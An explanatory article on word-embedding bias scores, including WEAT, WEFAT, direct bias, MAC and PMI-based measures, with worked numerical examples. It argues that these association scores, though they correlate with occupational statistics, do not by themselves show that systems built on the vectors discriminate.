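# Word-Embedding Bias Measures and Their Limits as Indicators of Discrimination

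## Word vectors, associations and the inference to discrimination

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model. An algorithm tracks which words occur near each other in a large body of text and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Web search, machine translation and chatbots all use such lists.

Text reflects social habits as well as the meanings of words. English writers pair *nurse* with *she* more often than with *he*, and mostly do the opposite with *engineer*, so the vector for *nurse* tends to lie closer to those for female words and the vector for *engineer* closer to those for male words. Since 2016 researchers have computed scores from that closeness and reported them as measures of bias. Many have also concluded that a hiring tool or a search engine built on such vectors will treat women and men differently.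 Establishing that is much harder than computing the scores, which anyone can do on a laptop.

### From neighbouring words to numbers

In the 1950s, linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, illustrates this with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who doesn't know the word but reads about ongchoi being sauteed with garlic and served over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because people write the same things about spinach and chard.

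The simplest word vector is a list of counts of the words that appear near a given word. For *cherry*, these could be counts of the words within, for example, four words on either side of each occurrence in Wikipedia. Jurafsky and Martin give 442 occurrences of *pie*, 8 of *data* and 2 of *computer*, so on these three counts the vector for *cherry* is (442, 8, 2). The vector for *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670) and the vector for *information* is (5, 3982, 3325).

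The usual way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one draws each as an arrow from the origin:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Without dividing by length, frequent words would look similar to almost everything, since they have large counts everywhere. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to -1 (opposite directions). *Information* scores 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

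A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a gender association arises from cosines. Let *she* be (4, 3) and *he* be (3, 4), both of length 5, and let *nurse* be (2, 0) and *engineer* (0, 10). The cosine of *nurse* is 8/(2 × 5) = 0.8 with *she* and 6/(2 × 5) = 0.6 with *he*. For *engineer* it is 0.6 with *she* and 0.8 with *he*. The *engineer* vector is five times as long as the *nurse* vector, but length does not affect the cosine. Because *she* and *he* are themselves very similar, with a cosine of 0.96, researchers use the gap between the two cosines rather than either one alone. *Nurse* is closer to *she* by 0.2, and *engineer* is closer to *he* by the same amount. The standard cosine score, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), averages gaps like these over lists of target words, such as occupations, and attribute words, such as *she*, *woman* and *daughter*.

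Real word vectors are shorter than a full tally of neighbouring words and harder to read. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) replaced counting with prediction. Its method, word2vec, has two versions, one that predicts a word from its neighbours and one, called skip-gram, that predicts the neighbours from the word. Skip-gram starts by giving every word a random vector. Each time *apricot* occurs next to *jam* in the text, the algorithm moves their vectors closer together and moves *apricot* away from a few randomly drawn words, such as *Tolstoy*. The random draws belong to a faster training method from a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). After training, the researcher discards the predictions and keeps the vectors, typically a few hundred numbers per word,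 none of which has a clear meaning by itself.

Mikolov and colleagues pointed out that subtracting the vector for *man* from that for *king* and adding *woman* gives a vector close to *queen*. The same arithmetic also yields stereotypes, and Jurafsky and Martin cite the finding that *father* is to *doctor* as *mother* is to *nurse*. They add that the nearest word is usually one of the three input words, so the method has to exclude those. Because *doctor* is an input here, it can never be the answer for *mother*, whatever the vectors are.

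The bias literature also often uses two other methods, GloVe and fastText. GloVe derives its vectors from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities over the whole body of text. *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced fastText, which represents a word as the sum of vectors for its fragments (*whe*, *her* and *ere* for *where*) and can therefore supply a vector for a word that was not in its training text.

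### Models that take the sentence into account

word2vec, GloVe and fastText all produce static vectors. *Nurse* gets the same numbers whether the sentence concerns a ward sister or somebody nursing a grudge. Newer language models produce contextual vectors, which change with the sentence. As Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe the process, the model splits the text into words and word fragments, looks up a fixed starting vector for each, and passes these through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100, that mix information from the rest of the text into every vector.

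The main families of language models differ in their training task. BERT and the related RoBERTa learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides of the gap, while GPT models learn to predict the next word from the preceding text. Developers then adapt a model to a job either by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that job, or by describing the job in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompting has become common with GPT models.

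Convolutional networks (CNNs) are an older design that handles images as well as text. A CNN slides small filters across its input, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a texture in a photograph or a short phrase in a sequence of word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, used a CNN to detect hate speech. They fed it static vectors and froze them so that training on the task could not alter them. Their detector is a downstream system, which is an application built on a model's vectors.

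### The test for people behind the test for vectors

Psychologists measured associations in people well before anyone measured them in word vectors. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which estimates the strength of a mental association from how quickly a person responds.

The subject sorts words with two keys, in five rounds. In the first, flower names go to the left key and insect names to the right. In the second, pleasant words go left and unpleasant words right. The third round combines the tasks, so flowers and pleasant words share a key. The fourth swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth combines the tasks again, now with insects and pleasant words on the same key. Most people find this last pairing awkward and respond more slowly. The score is the difference in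 response time between the two combined rounds. In the flower experiment, half of the 32 psychology students did the awkward pairing first, so that the effects of practice would not be mistaken for attitudes. In a later experiment, White subjects who described themselves as unprejudiced were still faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). They kept the psychologists' word lists, except for names too rare in the text, and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words by 1.50 standard deviations; the figure for the students who took the IAT was 1.35. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not comparable. The subjects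 of an IAT are people, whereas the "subjects" in WEAT are words, and their vectors pool the writing of everyone in the corpus without showing how those writers differ.

Inferring conduct from associations is also difficult with the IAT. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Project Implicit, the non-profit that runs the test online, describes the evidence that scores predict behaviour as mixed. It currently says that one test is unlikely to be a good predictor of what one person does on one occasion, though scores can predict behaviour across large groups. It is unclear which of these findings applies to software. A screening program uses the same vectors in thousands of cases, which seems comparable to behaviour across a large group, but it is still one decision-maker with one way of using them.

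### Association, decision, harm

Suppose a hospital group uses a program to rank applicants for nursing and engineering jobs. The vector for *engineer* may lie closer to male words, which is an association. The program may rank women below equally qualified men for the engineering job, and this difference in its decisions is an outcome gap. A woman may lose an interview and a salary because of that ranking, which is harm. The association doesn't affect the rankings if the program uses only licences and years of service. An outcome gap may also cause no job losses, because recruiters may never read the rankings.

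*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "racial bias" to mean quite different things. In some papers it meant word vectors that put African-American names nearer to unpleasant words. In others it meant sentiment programs whose scores shifted with the name in the sentence, or toxicity detectors that rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive. An association between vectors does not by itself affect anyone, but a toxicity detector's scores can lead to the removal of a person's post.

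Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when an automated system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. An engineer unfairly denied an interview suffers this kind of harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Stereotyping is the form that matters most for word vectors; *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also lists under-representation and denigration, among others. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give an example of representational harm from an earlier version of Google Translate. Turkish has one pronoun for *he* and *she*, and the program translated two sentences with that pronoun as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The translation presented a stereotype to the reader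 but did not deprive anyone of a job.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often upstream of allocational ones and damaging in their own right. Both claims seem right, but they need different evidence. A translation is itself the evidence that it stereotypes women, whereas showing that stereotyped vectors will reduce women's chances of being hired requires data on hiring. Associations between names and unpleasant words are a less clear case. Jurafsky and Martin count them as representational harm even before the vectors are used in any application, though one can doubt whether numbers that nobody reads demean anyone. Either way, these associations do not amount to discrimination in hiring.

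### The inference

Jurafsky and Martin warn that a program using embeddings to search for programmers or doctors might wrongly rank documents with women's names lower. The reasoning from a bias score to discrimination has three steps.

1. The score measures a real association in the vectors. *Engineer* does lie closer to male words, and would still do so if the researcher had picked other words to stand for "male".
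2. The downstream system uses that association when it handles a case.
3. That use changes decisions about people, so that women and men with the same qualifications get different results.

All three steps have to hold, and WEAT alone provides evidence only about step 1. Researchers have usually assumed the other two. Of the papers Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 54 dealt with embeddings, more than with any other topic. Across the whole survey, 30 papers gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The harm was typically a hypothetical effect of stereotypes on résumé filtering, which papers on embeddings were especially likely to cite.

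The paper that introduced WEAT contains a clear case. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the names, and applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took the names from that experiment and found that the European-American ones were closer to pleasant words, by 1.50 or 1.28 standard deviations depending on the word list. They describe this as replicating the hiring result, but they did not test a program that screens résumés. They assumed, in steps 2 and 3, that closeness to pleasant words corresponds to an interview invitation.

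Their discussion of applications gives more support for the inference to discrimination. They imagine a crude sentiment program that scores a review by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. Replacing a European-American name with an African-American one lowers the review's score. Here the inference from associations holds as far as the program's output, because the program only adds up associations. They also report that the gender association of 50 occupation words almost perfectly predicted which pronoun Google Translate would choose. This is evidence about a working system, but it is weaker than it looks because they took their scores from GloVe vectors, not from the translator's own. GloVe and the translator could have learned the same gender associations independently from similar text.

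The inventors of WEAT did not think that an association must lead to prejudiced action either. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post about the WEAT paper, uses "bias" in a morally neutral sense that covers the association of flowers with pleasantness as well as racial prejudice. It recommends leaving the vectors alone and changing how a system acts on them, much as people learn not to act on their own implicit biases. That advice makes sense only if steps 2 and 3 can fail. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that other researchers later turned WEAT from an indicator of bias into a predictor of it "via a somewhat muddy logical journey", and that the link to bias in applications was "assumed, but not confirmed".

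The same reasoning is also used in reverse, to infer from a low score that a system is safe. Much of the work on "debiasing" depends on this inference, since researchers alter the vectors until the score drops and expect the applications to improve. The inference assumes that unfairness enters a system only through the associations the score measures. The hospital's program could have perfectly balanced vectors for *nurse* and *engineer* and still learn, from twenty years of the hospital's own hiring records, to prefer men for the engineering post. A high score may at least prompt someone to check the system, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues name a false sense of security as the most important risk of relying on untested scores.

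## Cosine scores for occupations and demographic groups

A single pair of words is a poor basis for measuring bias. *Man*, for example, is also an exclamation and a verb, so its cosine with *engineer* mixes several meanings. Researchers therefore average over lists of words. Common scores differ in what they average and what they divide by, so one score can be zero while another is at its maximum for the same vectors.

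### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. X might contain *programmer* and *engineer*, Y *nurse* and *librarian*, A *man* and *male*, and B *woman* and *female*. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the journal version of the paper that introduced the test, start from the association of a single word w:

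s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A - mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer, on average, to the words in A. The test statistic is the total for one target list minus the total for the other:

S = sum of s(x, A, B) over X - sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size, written d, expresses the difference between the two lists in standard deviations:

d = (mean of s over X - mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

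The p-value is calculated by pooling the target words, splitting the pool into two equal lists in every possible way, and recomputing S for each split. It is the proportion of splits with a larger S than the original split. If list membership were unrelated to the associations, the original split would be no more likely than any other to have a large S. The article's text describes this as shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, as does the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, a later paper that extends WEAT to whole sentences.

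An invented example shows how the effect size is calculated. Let A be the male words, and let *engineer* and *programmer* have associations of 0.10 and 0.08, and *nurse* and *librarian* -0.06 and -0.08. The list means are 0.09 and -0.07, a difference of 0.16. The mean of all four associations is 0.01, so the deviations from it are 0.09, 0.07, -0.07 and -0.09. Their mean square is 0.0065, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0806. The effect size is 0.16/0.0806, or about 1.98.

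Dividing all four associations by 100 shrinks the difference to 0.0016 and the standard deviation to 0.000806, but d is still 1.98. The effect size therefore doesn't measure how large the gaps between cosines are. Adding 0.20 to each of the original associations also leaves d unchanged, although *nurse* and *librarian* would then have associations of 0.14 and 0.12, making them closer to the male words than to the female ones. So d can be high even when both lists lean the same way. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018) found a real example of this in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, using a related score. European-American and African-American names were both closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, but the tendency was stronger for European-American names.

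### Why the effect size stops at 2

The 1.98 in the example is almost the largest value possible. Write D for the difference between the two list means. When the lists are equally long, the overall mean lies halfway between the list means, so each of them is D/2 away from it. The variance of all the associations is then (D/2)² plus V, the average variance within the lists, and

d = D / √((D/2)² + V)

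V cannot be negative, so the denominator is at least D/2 and d is at most 2. d reaches 2 only when all the words within each list have the same association. In the example, D/2 is 0.08 and V is 0.0001, so d is just under 2. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues mention the maximum of 2.0 in a footnote to the 2016 draft.

Squaring the formula and dividing by 4 gives d²/4, the share of the variation among the target words that comes from the difference between the lists. WEAT's effect size thus describes how cleanly two lists separate, regardless of the distance between them. Psychologists usually compute Cohen's d, the measure it imitates, by dividing by the spread within each group, and that version has no upper limit. It would be 0.16/0.01 = 16 for the four occupations. The conventional labels for Cohen's d, with 0.8 as "large", do not apply to WEAT's effect size, which cannot exceed 2.

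These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words. Many statistics packages divide by one less than the number of words, which gives an effect size of 1.72 for the same four words and lowers the maximum possible effect size for four target words to 1.73. Two research groups can therefore report different effect sizes for identical vectors.

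The p-value is also limited by the small number of target words. Four words can be split into two pairs in only six ways, and the statistics for these splits are 0.32, 0.04, 0, 0, -0.04 and -0.32. The real split has the highest. The published formula counts only splits with a larger statistic, so p is 0. If the real split counts too, as the article's wording suggests, p is 1/6, or about 0.17, which is the lowest value any four target words can give under that count, however cleanly the two pairs separate.

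Longer word lists allow smaller p-values because there are more ways to split the words into two equal groups. Eight words on each side allow 12,870 splits, and 25 on each side allow about 126 trillion, too many to test individually. According to the supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a normal curve to the results and calculated the p-value from its tail. A reported value of 10⁻⁷ is partly an extrapolation, since 100,000 draws are too few to measure a probability of one in ten million directly.

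### Scores for single words, whole lists and several groups

WEAT compares two lists of targets, which is awkward for someone who has one list of fifty occupations and wants a number for each. For that purpose Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It divides a word's association by the spread of that word's own cosines:

WEFAT(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A - mean of cos(w, b) over B) / (standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together)

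A regression then relates these scores to a fact about each word, such as the percentage of workers in the occupation who are women. The maximum score is again 2, for the same reason. An occupation scores close to 2 if its cosines with the female words are all higher than its cosines with the male words and vary little within each list, even if the gap between the two lists is tiny.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, treated gender as a direction. They scaled every vector to length 1, subtracted *he* from *she*, and measured how far each occupation lies along the resulting direction. This method is close to WEAT. For vectors of length 1, the cosine of an occupation's vector w with *she* minus its cosine with *he* equals w · (*she* - *he*), so the two methods differ only by a constant factor, the length of *she* - *he*.

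To depend less on the quirks of one pair, they took ten, including *woman* and *man*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. They computed the difference vector for each pair and then the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction that accounts for most of their variation. This is their gender direction, g. For a list N of words that ought to be neutral, they define direct bias as

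DirectBias = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over N

The exponent c sets how strict the score is. With c = 1, the score is the average absolute cosine. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts in full, which Bolukbasi and colleagues consider suitable where even a slight preference would be unacceptable. Because the score uses absolute values, a list with as many female-leaning as male-leaning words can still get a high score, and the score does not show which way any word leans.

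Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured what they call indirect bias, the part of the similarity between two words that comes from gender even though neither word is gendered by definition. None of the other scores covers this. For example, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*. To measure indirect bias, they removed the gender component from both words' vectors, rescaled them to length 1 and computed the similarity again. Similarity to *softball* fell by 67% for *receptionist* and 35% for *waitress*, but hardly changed for *pitcher*, which has an obvious connection with softball. In principle, a program could pick up indirect bias from a résumé that mentions a softball team but contains no gendered words.

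Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used distances in place of angles. They averaged the vectors of the male words into one vector m and those of the female words into another, f. The relative norm distance of a list of occupations is

sum over the list of |w - m| - |w - f|

where the bars stand for the length of the difference vector. A positive result means that the occupations lie closer to the female words. (One sentence in the article has the sign the wrong way round.) For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the change from angles to distances matters little. Garg and colleagues, in the appendix to their 2017 preprint, compared the two versions on eight combinations of vectors, words and groups and found correlations between 0.973 and 0.999. What the score adds is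 a result for a whole list, since WEAT cannot show that occupations in general lean male.

Race and religion involve more than two groups. For three ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues compared a word's distance from one group with its average distance from the other two. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, proposed mean average cosine similarity (MAC), which works for any number of groups. It uses one list of targets, such as *church*, *synagogue* and *mosque*, and several lists of attributes that should have no connection with them. For each target, MAC averages 1 - cos(t, a) over each attribute list, then takes the mean of these averages across all targets and lists. Despite its name, MAC is an average distance, and a value nearer to 1 means a weaker association.

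The invented vectors from the previous section show how far apart the scores can be. They were *she* (4, 3), *he* (3, 4), *nurse* (2, 0) and *engineer* (0, 10). In the table, each WEAT list contains one word, and all vectors are scaled to length 1.

| Score | What it measures | Result for *nurse* and *engineer* |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | How cleanly two target lists separate | 2.00 |
| WEFAT | How cleanly one word's cosines with the two attribute lists separate | 2.00 for *nurse*, -2.00 for *engineer* |
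| Relative norm distance | Which group a whole list is closer to, on balance | 0.00 |
| Direct bias (c = 1) | How far words stray from neutral in either direction | 0.71 |
| MAC | How far the targets lie from all the attribute words | 0.30 |

WEAT and WEFAT take their most extreme possible values because scores cannot vary within a list of one word. The relative norm distance is zero because *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he* by exactly as much as *engineer* is closer to *he* than to *she*.

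*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) notes that MAC uses direct associations where WEAT uses contrasts. As a result, a word at (5, 5), exactly midway between *she* and *he*, has a MAC of 0.01, which is usually read as a far stronger association than the 0.30 for *nurse* and *engineer*. MAC can show that a group of words has moved away from a set of stereotypes, but not that one group is closer to them than another. Researchers have since proposed other cosine-type scores, such as RIPA and SAME, partly to fix defects in the older ones.

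### Names, school subjects and stereotypes

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten WEATs on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. Eight repeated published Implicit Association Tests (IATs), and the other two used the names from the résumé experiment. All ten gave the expected result, with effect sizes from 1.06 to 1.81. Mathematics words (1.06) and science words (1.24) were both closer to male terms than arts words were. Young people's names were closer to pleasant words than old people's names were (1.21). The word lists came from the psychologists, so it is hard to argue that the researchers picked them to suit the result.

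The highest effect size, 1.81, came from comparing eight male names, such as *John* and *Kevin*, with eight female names, such as *Amy* and *Donna*. The male names were closer to words such as *salary* and *office*, and the female names to words such as *parents* and *wedding*. The corresponding online IAT, with nearly 39,000 participants, had an effect size of 0.72. As with flowers and insects, the two figures are not comparable. The 1.81 means that the difference between the male and female lists accounts for more than four-fifths of the variation among these sixteen names.

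The career and family result seems secure for a set of common American names, but much less so for men's and women's names in general. Sutton and colleagues repeated the comparison on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, with larger lists of work and family words. The original male and female names again separated clearly. When the researchers replaced them with a much longer list from a baby-name website, only minor differences remained.

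The choice of algorithm matters less. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again found large, significant effects. The gender associations of the occupation words correlated at 0.88 between the two sets of vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues, using their own score and occupations, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between Google News and GloVe vectors. Two algorithms applied to different English texts thus order occupations similarly, which suggests that the ordering comes from the language.

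In the Google News vectors, the occupations furthest towards *she* were *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist*, and those furthest towards *he* were *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege*. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked ten American crowd workers to rate each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The ratings correlated moderately with the occupations' positions on the *she*-*he* line (rank correlation 0.51).

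Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direct bias of 0.08 across 327 occupations and took this as confirmation that many of them have a substantial gender component. For comparison, the average absolute cosine between two random directions in 300 dimensions is about 0.05. This comparison is only approximate because word vectors do not spread evenly in all directions, but it suggests that 0.08 is above chance and fairly small.

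Counting neighbouring words would reverse some of these associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, because writers mention what they think unusual. The vector for *nurse* still lies closer to the female words, since it reflects all the contexts in which the word appears. But the word *male* itself falls on the female side of the gender direction, and Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that phrases like *male nurse* are the cause. *Male* is also one of the eight words that stand for men in WEAT, which suggests that the choice of words can affect a score.

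Researchers have used MAC mainly to judge attempts to remove bias. Manzini and colleagues trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users and found a MAC of 0.623 for gender, 0.892 for race and 0.859 for religion. After they subtracted the directions they had identified with each kind of bias, all three figures moved closer to 1. The lists contain different words, and those in the gender lists may be closer together in ordinary usage, so it would be risky to conclude from the original figures that Reddit's language is more biased about gender than about race.

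### A century of occupations

The best evidence that these scores measure something real comes from employment data. For 50 occupations, the WEFAT scores in Caliskan and colleagues correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. Most official occupation categories have names of several words, and GloVe has no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened *chemical engineer* to *engineer* and dropped categories they could not shorten similarly. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as *Kelly* and *Jesse*, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 census.

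Other researchers found weaker agreement. Garg and colleagues compared Google News vectors with American figures for 2015 and found an r² of 0.499, or a correlation of about 0.71. Sutton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. The studies differ in their vectors, word lists and scores, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone why 0.90 is so much higher. Words with two meanings probably account for part of the difference. *Secretary* was among the most male occupations in the British comparison, perhaps because newswire reports often mention secretaries of state.

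Garg and colleagues then compared scores with census records for each decade from 1910 to 1990, using a separate set of vectors for each decade, trained on books and other American texts. The relation between score and women's share of an occupation was statistically significant in every decade, although the lowest r² was only 0.123. On average, the occupations were closer to male words throughout, but the gap shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as more women entered these jobs.

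An occupation with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero in the Google News vectors, but in the historical vectors it was closer to the male words in every decade. A male-leaning score therefore does not always mean that men outnumber women in an occupation.

The scores also reflect more than employment figures. Garg and colleagues calculated how far crowd workers' stereotype ratings of occupations, taken from Bolukbasi's study, departed from what each occupation's share of women would predict. They did the same for the vector scores, and the two sets of departures correlated at 0.811. When people think of a job as more feminine than its share of women would predict, its vector also tends to be closer to the female words than predicted.

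The results are weaker for ethnic groups. Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent each group and compared the scores with the 2010 census. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers, where the scores account for hardly any of the variation between occupations. The researchers had to exclude *smith*, the occupation closest to White surnames, because Smith is a common White surname. They also left out Black Americans because their method produced almost the same list of surnames for Black and White people. The historical study therefore provides no further evidence on WEAT's findings about African-American names.

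No census covers adjectives, so Garg and colleagues compared their scores with surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people had rated 230 adjectives as typical of men or of women. The scores agreed with the surveys only weakly (r² of at least 0.095). The pattern of gender associations changed more between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement, than between any other neighbouring decades. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 but outside the first hundred by 1990. Garg and colleagues warn against reading too much into single words, though, and in the Google News vectors *hysterical* is still closer to women than *emotional* is.

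Social scientists have since applied such scores more widely. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) used WEAT to compare gender stereotypes across 82 languages on Wikipedia and 75 in a general web crawl. *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024) placed 3,495 social categories, including occupations, on a gender dimension built from five female and five male words. Both papers use the vectors as data about people, much like survey responses.

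### What agreement with labour statistics establishes

The scores have a correlation of 0.90 with how many women work in an occupation, which is good evidence that the vectors describe society, or at least what people write about it. None of these studies compared the scores with a computer system's decisions, so they do not show that the scores predict discrimination by such a system.

Researchers can compute the score for *engineer* and check it against official statistics before anyone builds a program on the vectors. Neither result depends on how a program later uses them. One hospital program might rank applicants by the cosine between their résumés and the job title, while another ranks them by years of service and uses the vectors only to match *physician* with *doctor*. The first may well rank women lower for the engineering job, but researchers cannot use either result to distinguish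 it from the second.

The agreement with official statistics also makes it less clear what "bias" means. Caliskan and colleagues describe the gender distribution of occupations as "veridical", or accurate, while Bolukbasi and colleagues want to remove the same kind of association from any word that is neutral by definition. Both positions are reasonable, for different uses. A historian estimating how many women worked in a trade in 1930 needs vectors that reflect the workforce. A recruiter assessing one applicant does not, because the fact that most engineers are men is not evidence of whether a particular woman is a good engineer. An accurate association can therefore still lead to an unfair decision if a system uses it to judge individuals.

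Sutton and colleagues removed the component of each vector that lies along the difference between *himself* and *herself*. The correlation with British employment figures fell from 0.57 to 0.178 and was no longer statistically significant. The altered vectors therefore reflected the British labour market less closely, but the researchers did not test whether a program using them would treat women any better.

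Bolukbasi and colleagues give a more detailed, hypothetical version of the search example from the previous section. A university directory contains 127 web pages of computer science students that differ only in the names. Since the vectors place *John* closer than *Mary* to computing terms, a search engine that judges relevance by word vectors would rank John's page above Mary's. The outcome depends on the ranking rule as much as on the vectors, and one cannot work out the rule from a bias score.

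## Mutual-information scores for occupations and demographic groups

Mutual-information scores start from probabilities, which are easier to interpret than cosines. If the cosine similarity of *nurse* to *she* is 0.2 higher than to *he*, that difference does not show how often the words appear together in text. The simplest mutual-information scores need only word counts, while others estimate how much information about gender a model's vectors contain.

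### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance. For words x and y,

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The numerator is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words, drawn at random from the text, consists of x and y. The denominator is what that probability would be if the two words were independent. PMI is positive when the words occur together more often than chance predicts, zero when they are independent, and negative when they occur together less often than chance predicts.

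Suppose a text has 1,000,000 pairs of neighbouring words. *Nurse* is the first word in 1,000 of them, and a female word such as *she* is the second in 20,000. By chance, the two would occur together in 1,000 × 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 pairs. If they actually occur together in 80, the PMI is log(80/20) = log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If a male word is the second in 40,000 pairs, and 40 of those begin with *nurse*, the PMI is zero because 40 is also the number expected by chance.

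Researchers can apply PMI to a model's output as well as to its training text. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) placed a blank next to the names of politicians from a list of 250,000 and had six language models fill it in. The researchers computed the PMI between the politicians' gender and each adjective or verb that the models produced. They expected *pregnant* to have a high PMI with women, but thought that *successful* and *intelligent* should have a PMI near zero with every gender. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), which used PMI alongside WEAT, applied the same standard to *honourable* for both race and gender. A high PMI therefore counts as a stereotype only if someone has decided that the word should be neutral.

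### A bias score with a confidence interval

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, studied a score that subtracts one PMI from another. Let A be a list of female words, B a list of male words and C an occupation. Then

bias(C) = PMI(A, C) - PMI(B, C)

The probability of finding A and C together is p(A) times p(C|A), the probability of C near a word from A. PMI(A, C) therefore equals log [p(C|A) / p(C)], and the same holds for B. In the subtraction, the overall frequency of the occupation cancels:

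bias(C) = log [p(C|A) / p(C|B)]

In the invented text, *nurse* makes up 80 of the 20,000 words next to female words, or 0.4%, and 40 of the 40,000 next to male words, or 0.1%. The ratio is 4, so the score is log 4, as before.

*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), the revised version of the paper, reports a score of 1.317 for *nurse* in English Wikipedia. Since e^1.317 is 3.73, *nurse* is 3.73 times as likely to appear within a given distance of a female word as of a male word. The score corrects for how often the text refers to women and men overall, so it doesn't mean that Wikipedia mentions female nurses 3.73 times as often as male ones. In the invented text, for example, the ratio is 4, although *nurse* occurs near female words only twice as often as near male words.

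The score for *nurse* is strongly female even though *male nurse* is a more common phrase than *female nurse*. Valentini and colleagues used the same eight words for each gender as Caliskan and colleagues and pooled the counts within each list. Pronouns dominate the totals because they are far more frequent than *male* and *female*. WEAT weights the eight words in each list equally, so an unusual pattern in the use of *male* affects its score more.

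The PMI score is also close to a log odds ratio, a standard quantity in medical statistics. Write a for the number of times the occupation occurs near female words and a′ for the number of times any other word does. Let b and b′ be the same counts for male words. The ratio inside the logarithm is

[a / (a + a′)] / [b / (b + b′)]

Any one occupation makes up a tiny part of what appears near *she* or *he*, so a′ is much larger than a, and b′ is much larger than b. Replacing a + a′ with a′ and b + b′ with b′ therefore hardly changes the result, and it gives the odds ratio, (a/a′) / (b/b′). In the invented text, the odds ratio is 4.01 and the exact ratio is 4.

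Statisticians already know the sampling error of a log odds ratio. Its standard error is

SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/a′ + 1/b′) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With counts of 80 and 40, the standard error is 0.19 and the interval runs from 1.01 to 1.77. *Nurse* is then between 2.7 and 5.8 times as likely near female words. In a text one-twentieth the size, with counts of 4 and 2, the score would still be 1.39, but the interval would run from -0.3 to 3.1 and would include zero. If a or b is zero the score does not exist, so Valentini and colleagues add a small number to every count.

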